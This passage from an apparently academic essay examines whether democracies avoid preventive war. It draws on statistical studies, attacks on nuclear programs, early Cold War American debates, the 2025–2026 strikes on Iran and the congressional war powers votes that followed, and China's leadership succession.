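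Speeches cannot show which explanation is right, because a leader buying time and a leader afraid of voters would both have talked about peace. The most useful documents would be private ones written before each decision: cabinet minutes, the military chiefs' assessments, and ministers' diaries and letters. If ministers rejected an attack after the chiefs advised that it would fail, or kept discussing when new aircraft would be ready, that would support Ripsman and Levy. If the chiefs thought an attack could succeed and ministers rejected it because of the next election or a likely revolt in Parliament, that would support the first explanation. The order of events matters too, since a minister who has already ruled out war for political reasons may ask the military for reasons to justify that decision. The minutes for 1936 could also contain mostly military reasons for waiting even if voters'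 resistance to rearmament, which Baldwin feared, had helped make Britain weak.

British and French papers from 1933 and 1934 would be especially valuable. Germany was much weaker then, so the wish to buy time explains less of Britain's and France's inaction. If their leaders saw the danger and thought they could stop it easily, their inaction would be good evidence of a political constraint. If they had not yet recognized the danger, they had no preventive motive and the case tests neither theory. The French records need separate study, because a government that waited for Britain may have been ready to act with an ally.

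If Ripsman and Levy are right that British leaders expected their position to improve, Britain's restraint does not show how a democracy responds to lasting decline. That would remove one of Schweller's best-known cases of democratic restraint without giving his critics a case of a democracy that attacked.

### What the statistical studies measure

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by comparing many pairs of states, in peace as well as war. In the first general study of this kind, *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) defined the preventive motive in a way he could measure. He found that it was often present when wars broke out but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. This result counts against any simple version of the theory, but it is what one would expect if relative decline is common and most of it is too slow to make fighting worthwhile.

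The result may also reflect the difficulty of measuring the motive. Leaders act on what they expect to happen, while most data record the power that states actually had. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and estimate its chance of winning a later war. They found that a state is more likely to start a war against another state whose expected chance of winning is rising. This finding supports the theory, unlike Lemke's, and the newer measure is closer to what the theory describes. But it is still a researcher's forecast, and does not account for misjudgments at the time, such as those of a dictator misled by his advisers or an intelligence service that overrates an enemy's new tanks.

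Neither main finding compares democratic with autocratic attackers. A simple model shows what such a comparison would need. Let D be the decline a state expects, and let A be 1 if that state is an autocracy and 0 if it is a democracy. A researcher could then estimate

log-odds of attacking = b0 + b1 × D + b2 × A + b3 × (D × A).

The log-odds rise as the probability of an attack rises. The coefficient b1 measures how strongly democracies respond to expected decline, b2 measures how much more likely autocracies are than democracies to attack when they expect no decline, and b3 measures how much more strongly autocracies respond to expected decline than democracies do. In Schweller's theory, b1 is close to zero and b3 is positive. If regime type is irrelevant, b2 and b3 are both zero. Bell and Johnson found that states in general respond to expected decline, and Weeks found that some autocracies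 start more disputes, but the argument about preventive war is mostly about b3.

With so few wars, b3 is hard to estimate. If the attacker was in serious decline in a third of the 67 wars between states in the Correlates of War list, and democracies started a fifth of those, only four or five cases would be democratic. Testing Weeks's theory would require separate estimates for machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen, with even fewer wars for each.

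Newer work suggests that researchers have also been studying the wrong cases. Schub's *Unfair Fights* argues that preventive war is more likely when the declining state starts with a large advantage, because a smaller shift in power is then enough to make bargaining fail. In Schub's model, a dominant state expects a more certain victory with smaller losses, and the data support the prediction. The worked example shows the same tendency even without those assumptions. A state with a 60 percent chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by about 6 percentage points, while a state with a 90 percent chance attacks if it expects a fall of about 2 points. The stronger state could already take nearly everything by force, so it has less to gain from the generous terms its rival offers at first.

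If Schub is right, the approach to parity between two great powers, the subject of most classic theories, is not especially dangerous, and Japan's attack in 1941 is even more of an exception. Schweller's exception for weak opponents would also cover the situation in which preventive attacks are most likely. Democracies could have a clean record against serious rivals partly because states of any kind rarely start preventive wars against such rivals.

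### Attacks on nuclear programs

A nuclear weapon can change the balance between two states faster than economic growth can. Levy calls the nuclear threshold the clearest example of a limited shift in power that may provoke a preventive response. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorized it but it never took place, the state asked another country for help, or cabinet-level officials advocated it in private.

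Fuhrmann and Kreps found three predictors of which states' nuclear programs other states want to attack: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the program, and differing foreign policy interests. The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, and a team that reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code got the same figures. Their theory treats regime type as a characteristic of the target, so this result does not show whether democracies or autocracies are more likely to attack.

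Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation discouraged attacks. This is hard to interpret because their measure counts a raid that a government planned but called off for fear of retaliation the same as one it carried out. The measure is good at showing what makes leaders want to attack, but it can hide whatever stops them, including voters and legislatures.

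Individual cases suggest that the expected consequences of an attack did affect leaders' decisions. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but canceled it at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation.

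The table sorts the known attacks by the kind of government that carried them out. It follows Fuhrmann's survey up to 2007 and groups together repeated raids in the same campaign.

| Date | Attacker | Attacker's regime | Target | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Democracies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Second World War |
| 1980 | Iran | Autocracy | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Iran–Iraq War |
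| 1981 | Israel | Democracy | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | No active war between them |
| 1984 onward | Iraq | Autocracy | Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1991 | United States | Democracy | Iraqi nuclear sites | Gulf War |
| 1991 | Iraq | Autocracy | Israel's Dimona site (the missiles missed) | Gulf War |
| 1993 | United States | Democracy | Iraqi enrichment plant | Dispute over UN inspections |
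| 1998 | United States and Britain | Democracies | Iraqi machine-tool plant | Campaign against Iraqi weapons programs |
| 2007 | Israel | Democracy | Syria's al Kibar reactor | No active war between them |
| June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Democracies | Iranian sites, including Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow | Twelve-Day War, which Israel began |
| March 2026 | Israel and the United States | Democracies | Iran's Natanz site | War the two began on February 28 |

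The last two rows come from more recent sources. Marom (2025), in *Spotlight Report*, lists Israeli strikes on six nuclear locations in the first week of the 2025 war. For 2026, Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, lists Iran's report of an attack on Natanz on March 1. The table leaves out impacts near the Bushehr power plant that spring. Iran's regulator reported, on a site hosted by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, that a projectile landed very close to the plant's fence on April 4. But as the newspaper Iran Daily notes, neither attacker has said it targeted the plant, and fragments from strikes on nearby military sites may have caused the impacts.

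Counts of preventive wars also leave out sabotage and assassination. USIP's *Timeline* of attacks on Iran attributed to Israel begins in 2010, with the killing of a physics professor and the Stuxnet computer virus, which reportedly infected 30,000 computers at 14 or more Iranian facilities. Including such operations would add mostly to the democracies' total.

Democracies carried out the attacks in eight of the 11 rows, including every row in which the attacker was not responding to a war already in progress. Autocracies bombed nuclear sites only during wars that had begun for other reasons, and Iraq's raids on Bushehr were part of a broader campaign against Iranian industry. On its face, this is the opposite of what Schweller's theory predicts.

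However, the pattern reflects opportunity as well as willingness, since an autocrat without the means to attack can look restrained. Only Israel, the United States and Britain have attacked nuclear programs outside an existing war, and all three had capable air forces or missiles and hostile states to use them against. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona after Israel's raid on Osiraq, but needed help that Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in giving.

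Attacks that governments considered but did not carry out are a partial check. Fuhrmann's survey describes about ten, split evenly between democracies and autocracies. The democracies were India against Pakistan, South Korea against North Korea, and the United States against the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. The autocracies were Egypt and Libya against Israel, Pakistan against India, and the Soviet Union against China and South Africa. The Soviet Union is the most informative autocracy because it had the means to attack, yet it attacked neither of the two nuclear programs it considered attacking. This is too little evidence to establish that autocracies are as cautious as democracies, but it gives no sign that autocracies attack nuclear programs more readily.

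The targets are more one-sided. Fuhrmann points out that every state attacked to keep it from getting nuclear weapons was a nondemocracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, built or considered building them. Officials have sometimes cited a rival's regime as a reason to act. The American national security adviser Brent Scowcroft thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behavior made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous. But many of the democracies were also allies of the states best able to attack them, and the United States would not have bombed British nuclear plants in the 1950s even if Britain had not been a democracy.

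### Whether limited strikes count against Schweller

Israel's raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, so Schweller's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths excludes it, as it does Israel's raid on Syria. Both raids are still useful for testing his reasons for expecting democracies to avoid preventive war. They put too little burden on voters to test the argument about the burden of war, but they do test whether open debate or moral objections to killing people because of a forecast will stop an attack. Moral objections did not stop Israel's government, and it could avoid open debate by preparing both raids in secret.

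Those objections can matter even when an attack would be easy. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been simple, but that bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would have caused "severe blowback." He refused, and Israel destroyed the reactor on its own. Two elected leaders thus made opposite decisions about the same target. The most obvious reason is that the reactor was a greater danger to Israel, and it is unclear from Bush's remark whether he feared the reaction at home or abroad.

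Limited strikes also let leaders get around the domestic penalty. Suppose voters would forgive a raid but impose a penalty of 0.3 for starting a war. If a leader thinks a raid has a 10 percent chance of leading to war, the expected penalty is 0.03, far below the 0.13 needed to prevent an attack in the original worked example. But a government that takes this gamble five times has a 41 percent chance of at least one war. Some leaders accept the risk openly. William Perry, the American defense secretary during the 1994 North Korean crisis, later said the administration had been prepared to risk a war to stop the nuclear program.

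Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria. Fuhrmann had warned that an attacker would probably need to destroy several separate facilities, which made success substantially less likely than at a single reactor. The United States and Israel attacked anyway. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* reports that American bombs damaged the underground plant at Fordow in June 2025, but that the extent of the damage was unclear. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* records that Vice President J. D. Vance described that operation as very narrow. Eight months later the United States and Israel began a war that has now lasted more than nine months and drawn in several other states. That war is too large to count as a raid under Schweller's distinction between raids and wars.

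The 2026 war is nonetheless difficult to code. American officials accused Iran of building up its nuclear and missile programs, which is a preventive argument, but Iran's overall position had been getting worse. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports that before June 2025, Israel had weakened Hamas and Hezbollah and destroyed air defenses near important Iranian nuclear sites, while Iran had lost an ally when Syria's government fell. Israel may have both feared a future Iranian bomb and seen an unusually good chance to attack. Under the loose definition, the war is preventive if it would not have happened without that fear. To call it preventive under the strict definition, a researcher would need private records showing that the fear outweighed the opportunity and any wish to bring down the Iranian government.

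Schweller's exception for weak opponents could cover Iran, but it would also cover every peacetime raid in the table. His claim would then apply only to strong rivals, and the record contains about five opportunities for a democracy to attack one.

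## Whether voters, legislatures and advisers stop elected leaders

There are few preventive wars to compare, but researchers can test each part of the argument for democratic restraint separately. Survey experiments measure which attacks voters would accept, and archives record what officials told each other when they considered attacking. Israel and the United States have also attacked Iran twice since June 2025, so researchers can closely examine the constraints on two elected governments.

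### What voters will accept

In the most relevant experiment, *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) polled people in Britain and the United States. Respondents read that a country would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, had refused to stop developing it, and had unclear motives. They also read that attacking its nuclear sites now would prevent it from making any nuclear weapons. Tomz and Weeks randomly varied whether the country was described as a democracy, then asked respondents whether they would support an attack.

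| Respondents | Support for attacking an autocracy | Support for attacking a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| British | 34% | 21% |
| American | 53% | 42% |

Tomz and Weeks wanted to explain the democratic peace, so they were most interested in the gap between the two columns. For preventive war, the overall level of support matters at least as much. An American president who proposed striking an autocracy's nuclear program would start with about half the public in favor, while a British prime minister would have to win over a skeptical public. The domestic penalty k therefore seems to differ a good deal between these two established democracies.

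Respondents considered a democracy less threatening than an otherwise identical autocracy and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. These two judgments explained most of the gap in support, while expectations of losses or failure explained little. This partly supports Schweller's moral argument, since people do reject some preventive attacks because they think them wrong. But they object less when the target is an autocracy, the kind of rising state that Schweller expects a democracy to fear.

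Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue that race explains the result, because people may assume that a democracy's population is white. Tomz and Weeks have published a response. The dispute is about why respondents were less willing to strike democracies, and it doesn't change the finding that about half of the Americans surveyed were willing to strike an autocracy.

A more serious limitation is that respondents were told the attack would succeed. They did not have to consider whether the intelligence was wrong or the raid might grow into a war, and they were not told how many people would die. When 1,046 American adults judged hypothetical strikes in January 2023, casualties influenced their support more than any other factor. The 53 percent is therefore probably close to the most support an American president could expect for an attack that might be long or bloody, at least before making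 a case for it.

Public opinion restrains leaders only if they take it into account. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, gave members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical crisis and varied what they read about the public's views. The members were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and they expected serious consequences for defying it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with British parliamentarians and with government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons against an adversary that had none.

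Both experiments suggest that voters can influence decisions about war, as Schweller assumes. They also show that this influence can weaken restraint. If the public wants an attack, a leader who answers to voters has a reason to attack that a secure dictator lacks.

### American debates about the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

In the early Cold War, the pressure for preventive war came mainly from inside the American government. Some officials wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before 1949, and several others proposed preventive war after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The White House disowned the speech, and a week after it Truman dismissed the commandant of the Air War College. Matthews left the next year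 to become ambassador to Ireland.

Officials apparently risked less by recommending preventive war to Truman in private than by talking about it in public. In January 1951, Stuart Symington, who ran the agency that planned for wartime mobilization, proposed warning the Soviet Union that further aggression would bring atomic attack. Truman was scornful, but Symington stayed in the administration.

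Eisenhower's first two years in office are a better test than Truman's. By then the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, so a shortage of bombs no longer explained restraint. The Soviet Union had far fewer, but it tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 and would soon be able to devastate American cities. A month after that test, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the burden of staying ready for a Soviet attack indefinitely. If that burden threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, he wrote, they might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment they could choose.

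In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear forces became a serious danger. Army chief of staff Matthew Ridgway objected that this violated the country's founding principles and that most Americans would find it abhorrent. Eisenhower sided with Ridgway. By early 1955, official policy ruled out both preventive war and attempts to provoke one.

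Eisenhower had several reasons for rejecting preventive war. In June 1954, he told senior officers that victory would leave a ruined and starving region from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asked what the civilized world would do about it. He also thought a surprise attack went against American traditions. In his diary in January 1956, he considered striking first after a warning that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Congress would have to meet in secret, declare war, and stay in session until the American attack began, and he thought Congress could not do this.

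The diary entry is unusually good evidence that the separation of powers restrained a president, because Eisenhower wrote it for himself and had no one to persuade. But he had other reasons for restraint, including doubts about governing a devastated Soviet Union, which a dictator might have shared. He also assumed that he needed a declaration of war, and constitutional limits of this kind restrain presidents in advance only if they believe the limits apply.

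Silverstone (2007), in *Preventive War and American Democracy*, attributes the restraint of these years to a norm, the belief among politicians and citizens that preventive war went against the country's character. In his account, this belief decisively influenced how the United States dealt with growing Soviet and Chinese power. By the early 1990s the norm had disappeared. The Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea, and the next administration invaded Iraq. The journalist Peter Beinart noticed the same change during a later crisis over North Korea, when politicians objected to the consequences of an attack but hardly anyone in mainstream foreign policy called the idea itself abhorrent.

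In *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds that preventive thinking was common among American leaders long before 2002, including Franklin Roosevelt in 1941 and the officials who dealt with North Korea in 1994. He therefore sees George W. Bush's strategy as less of a break with the past than its critics did. Trachtenberg had earlier linked American caution to the military balance in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), arguing that in the years after the first Soviet nuclear test, officials avoided a confrontation while the United States was unprepared and became more assertive as rearmament took effect.

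The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Silverstone explains why presidents did not attack, while Trachtenberg shows that they and their advisers thought seriously about it. Eisenhower's letter and the study group's proposal show that the idea was not fully taboo, since a full taboo would have kept it out of official papers. The norm may still have made attacking harder to justify. Ridgway could appeal to it in a confidential memorandum and expect it to matter to the president.

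The weakness of later enemies may also explain the decline of the norm. North Korea in 1994 and Iraq in 2003 were far weaker than the Soviet Union in 1954, and officials who had once rejected preventive war as immoral may have found it easier to consider against an enemy that could not destroy American cities. Separating the two causes requires cases in which American leaders faced a weak rival while the norm was strong. The best available cases are Cuba in 1962 and China shortly afterward.

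When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb them without warning. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared this to Pearl Harbor. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, made a similar argument. The president chose a naval blockade instead. The two men's objection probably helped change the discussion, but bombing was also risky. Air Force officers could not promise to destroy every missile, and the Soviet Union, which was far stronger than Cuba, might have retaliated.

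### China's bomb and the beliefs of leaders

Kennedy was more willing to consider attacking China's nuclear program. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the planning from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963, Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, but American officials kept studying air strikes and covert operations.

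In the spring of 1964, under President Lyndon Johnson, a State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack might miss facilities the United States had not found. On September 15, Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack to stop it. They left open the possibility of bombing the program if fighting with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb a month later.

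Congress and the public had little part in this. Officials kept the planning secret, and the main objections came from analysts who doubted that the danger justified an attack. The presidential election was seven weeks away when Johnson's advisers met, and he was campaigning as the candidate less likely to start a nuclear war. This probably made an attack less appealing, though the strategic arguments against it could have been enough to rule it out.

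Political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks the change from Kennedy to Johnson was important. In *All Options on the Table* (2021), she argues that leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons explain their interest in preventive force better than their countries' institutions do. She considers whether a leader thinks the spread of nuclear weapons is generally dangerous, and whether he thinks his country could deter the particular state that is building them. Kennedy was pessimistic on both counts, and Johnson was more confident. They governed under the same constitution within a year of each other and faced the same Chinese program, so institutions cannot easily explain why Kennedy was more interested in attacking it.

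Whitlark's argument fits the worked example if beliefs change a leader's estimate of p2, the later chance of winning. Suppose two presidents face the same domestic penalty of 0.15. The first thinks the rival's new weapon will reduce his country's chance of winning to 0.3, so only a penalty above 0.22 would stop him, and he attacks. The second has more faith in deterrence and expects the chance to fall only to 0.45. A penalty above about 0.09 would stop him, so he waits.

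Inferring a leader's beliefs from his decisions and then using those beliefs to explain the decisions would be circular. Whitlark tries to avoid this by looking for evidence of each leader's beliefs from before he took office. The comparison between Kennedy and Johnson is still imperfect. Johnson knew that Khrushchev had refused to help, and he had a growing war in Vietnam to manage. Kennedy also never ordered an attack, so the case shows more clearly that the two presidents differed in their interest in attacking than that they would have acted differently.

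Whitlark also studied Israeli prime ministers, and the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor shows that a determined one can override his advisers. The heads of Israel's foreign intelligence service and military intelligence opposed the raid. Opposition leader Shimon Peres learned of the plan and wrote to Prime Minister Menachem Begin urging him to abandon it. Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb could bring another Holocaust. With his cabinet's support, he went ahead three weeks before an election, which his party narrowly won.

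Peres might well have decided differently as prime minister, so it mattered whom Israelis had elected. Voters can influence preventive war by choosing leaders as well as by punishing them. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo found that when Israelis and Americans compared hypothetical parties or candidates, security policy influenced their choice about as much as economic policy did. If Whitlark is right, elections may encourage or restrain preventive war mainly through the winners' beliefs. Democracies would then have no consistent tendency toward peace, though voters could still replace a leader whose beliefs proved disastrous.

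### The decisions to attack Iran

Israel gave a preventive reason for attacking Iran on June 13, 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within a year, or perhaps a few months, though the Israeli army called the attack "preemptive." American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When the United States joined the attack nine days later, President Donald Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

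American officials gave more varied reasons for the war that began on February 28, 2026. They mentioned Iran's nuclear program and missiles, its support for armed groups abroad, its killing of protesters, and the chance to bring down its government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was an imminent threat to American bases because Israel was about to attack Iran, which would retaliate against the bases. Trump said he thought the Iranians were going to attack first. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that they were. American military intelligence thought Iran could not build missiles able to reach the United States before 2035.

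Both governments presented a largely preventive decision as a preemptive one by claiming that an attack was imminent. Officials would have had little reason to do so if they thought the public saw no difference. Silverstone's norm therefore seems to still have some influence on how leaders justify attacks, even though it did not stop these attacks.

In Israel, Netanyahu faced almost no domestic penalty for attacking Iran in 2025. The leaders of the main Jewish opposition parties endorsed the attack, and in polls that week more than 80 percent of Jewish Israelis supported it, while most Arab citizens opposed it. The security cabinet had approved the operation in secret the night before. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack began, so few people outside the government expected it.

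Americans were much less willing. In an Economist/YouGov poll in mid-June 2025, 16 percent wanted their armed forces to get involved and 60 percent did not. In a CNN poll just after the American strikes, 44 percent approved and 56 percent disapproved. The questions differed, so the change in support may be smaller than it looks. But Republicans seem to have followed the president. Only 23 percent of them had wanted to get involved, but 82 percent approved after Trump ordered the strikes. A leader who consulted polls before an attack would therefore underestimate how much his own party's voters would support him afterward.

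About half of Tomz and Weeks's American respondents supported attacking an autocracy that was six months from a nuclear bomb, far more than wanted to join the war against Iran in 2025. In the experiment, the country was certainly building a weapon and an attack was certain to work. Neither was clear in Iran's case, and Americans also remembered the long war in Iraq.

### What Congress did

Congress did not vote on either attack beforehand. It had little warning in 2025 but several weeks' warning in 2026, because the United States had visibly assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq. But according to Breaking Defense (2026), Congress first had a chance to respond on the fifth day of the war, when the Senate considered a resolution to stop it. The House rejected a similar measure the next day, which Axios' *House rejects Iran war powers measure* (2026) described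 as amounting to an endorsement of the campaign.

| Date | Chamber | Votes for and against limiting the war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate | 47–53 | Failed |
| March 4, 2026 | Senate | 47–53 | Failed |
| March 5, 2026 | House | 212–219 | Failed |
| Early June 2026 | House | 215–208 | Passed, not binding |
| June 23, 2026 | Senate | 50–48 | Passed, not binding |
| July 2026 | House and Senate | Narrow majority in the House | Passed in the House, failed in the Senate |

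The Senate's 2025 vote came after a ceasefire. Legis1's *Senate Rejects Iran War Powers Resolution, Clearing Path for Continued Military Operations* notes that the margin was the same as in the vote the following March. Party loyalty explains most of the votes, though one Republican and one Democrat crossed party lines in March.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to get authorization from Congress within 60 days or begin withdrawing them. The deadline for the Iran war passed in 2026 without authorization. States Newsroom's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war* reports that the Senate's seventh attempt to limit the war failed soon afterward, although Republican Lisa Murkowski supported such a measure for the first time.

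By June, enough Republicans had changed their minds or stayed away that both chambers directed Trump to withdraw. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time since the law was adopted. Two Republican senators were absent, so their party lacked the votes to block the measure. Fortune's *Trump's Iran war provoked the Senate* (2026) quotes Trump calling the vote "poorly timed and meaningless." After a ceasefire collapsed in July, he continued the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then proposed suing the administration.

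Trump could ignore the June resolution because it did not go to him for signature. The 1973 law let Congress end a war this way, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that such measures are not binding. Congress has to pass a bill or joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The June resolution fell 17 votes short of that in the Senate and 75 short in the House.

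This nearly reverses the arrangement that Eisenhower described in his diary. A majority in either chamber can prevent a war if the president must ask Congress first, but once he has attacked, 34 senators can keep the war going by upholding his veto. Whether the president attacks before legislators vote may therefore matter more than how many of them oppose the war.

Congress has more power over money, because a president can veto a bill that cuts off spending but needs Congress to approve new spending. Fortune reports that the Pentagon estimated that the war's first week cost $11.3 billion, and by June was asking for about $80 billion, mostly to replace what the war had used. A majority in one chamber can refuse such a request. But the armed forces begin a war with weapons and fuel that Congress has already paid for, so a refusal limits a long war much more than a short one.

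### What the war cost its leaders

Early in March, Trump said his administration expected the 2026 war with Iran to last four to five weeks, though it could go on far longer. NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Block Effort to Curb Trump’s War Powers on Iran* reports that six American service members had died by then. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, raised fuel prices and the cost of living. By July, most Americans wanted the war to end immediately, according to a University of Maryland poll described in Stoddard's *Majority of Americans want Iran war to end now, poll finds* (2026).

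In the November elections, Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) reports that 34 percent of voters called the Iran war "crucial" to their vote. Vice President J. D. Vance blamed the war for the defeat, while Trump said he would "do it again." A week later, Lange's *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* (2026) reported that 71 percent of Americans wanted Congress to pass a law ending the war. In the same poll, 93 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans wanted such a law, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters/Ipsos Poll Finds 71% Want Congress to Pass Bill Ending Iran War* (2026).

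It is hard to say how much of the defeat was due to the war. A president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes a survey that found widespread exhaustion with Trump himself among voters. High prices also hurt Republicans, though the war partly caused them.

Voters may have punished Trump's party for starting an unprovoked war or for the war's length and expense. In the worked example, only the first counts as a penalty k. Most Americans also disapproved of the 2025 strikes, but those strikes were brief and did no obvious lasting damage to Trump, which suggests that results mattered more than the absence of provocation. The comparison is imperfect because no national election followed soon after the 2025 strikes. If results did matter more, the midterm result gives future presidents a stronger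 reason to avoid long wars than to avoid preventive attacks that they expect to be short.

Israel's election in October 2026 is even harder to interpret. It was the first since the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, so voters had much more than Iran to judge. *Netanyahu survives another day with unexpectedly clear backing of Israeli Jews* (Scheer, Ayyub and Obeid, 2026) reported on October 28 that a clear majority of Israeli Jews had supported Netanyahu. But *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (PBS News, 2026) gave his bloc only 53 of 120 seats, down from a peak of 68 in the previous parliament. *Benjamin Netanyahu vs Gadi Eisenkot* (The Jerusalem Post) described him as still in office without a majority, facing an opposition too divided to replace him easily.

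### Before an attack and after it

Legislatures can stop an attack when leaders ask them first. In August 2013, British Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria, whose government had used chemical weapons. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and dropped the plan. President Barack Obama then asked Congress to authorize strikes, found little support, and accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons instead. Neither attack would have been preventive in the sense used here. Legislatures may also approve an attack, as Congress did with Iraq in 2002, and leaders who expect a refusal have a strong reason not to ask.

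The prospect of losing an election also deters an attack less than the eventual loss might suggest. Suppose voters will impose a penalty of 0.3 on a president's party if a war goes badly, and the president thinks there is a 40 percent chance of that. Because he cannot run again, he cares half as much about the party's losses as about his own. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, less than half of the 0.13 needed to prevent the attack in the original worked example.

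Secrecy further reduces the number of people who can object, because it excludes voters and most legislators and leaves only the leader's colleagues and professional advisers. They have the best information, and a leader may listen to them, as Eisenhower did to Ridgway. But he can overrule them, as Begin did, and he usually chose them. Ministers whose parties can bring down a coalition are in a stronger position than intelligence chiefs or American cabinet secretaries, whom a leader can dismiss. Moshe Sharett's support within the Israeli government gave him similar strength until Ben-Gurion removed him.

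A fast attack limits what voters, legislators and advisers can do to stop it. The American part of the 2025 attack took one night. In 2026 the bombing began within ten hours of Trump's order, although the military preparations had taken weeks. Once the fighting starts, a legislator who votes to stop it can look disloyal to the troops, and the president's own voters tend to support him. Opposition has time to grow only if the war lasts. Congress took nearly four months to pass even a symbolic resolution against the 2026 war, and by then the two countries had already signed a memorandum meant to end it.

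The remaining constraints are weaker when people expect few casualties, because most people judge an attack by its likely losses. Before an attack, however, much of their information about those losses comes from a government that wants to attack. Trump's forecast of a short war probably limited the opposition he faced in March.

Leaders' own beliefs affect the decision even when it is made in secret. They were probably an important reason Eisenhower rejected preventive war and Begin bombed Osiraq. A large war against a great power would be difficult to prepare in secret or to present as requiring little sacrifice, so voters and legislators would probably have more influence over it than they had over the attacks on Iran. They would have much less influence over a covert or very brief attack on the same rival.

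## How constrained China's leadership is

Xi Jinping never faces voters, so any domestic penalty for starting a war would have to come mainly from the Communist Party or the army. Weeks's typology would class China as a "machine" if insiders can remove him and as a "boss" regime if they cannot. Weeks codes post-Mao China as a machine, but her data end before Xi became party leader in 2012.

### Term limits and succession

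After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, retirement ages and regular party meetings to prevent anyone from ruling as Mao had. This worked for a time. When Jiang Zemin retired as party leader in 2002, he was the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or falling to a coup. His successor, Hu Jintao, stepped down after ten years.

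Shirk (2018), a political scientist and former American diplomat, argues in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that Xi has returned China to personal rule. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. That limit had never applied to Xi's most important post, general secretary of the party, which has no written term limit. Hu's advisers had hoped Hu would add one to the party constitution, but he never did. Jiang set a retirement age of 70 for top leaders in 1997 to get rid of a rival, and exempted himself although he was 71. So when Xi took a third term as general secretary in 2022, he broke a custom but no written party rule.

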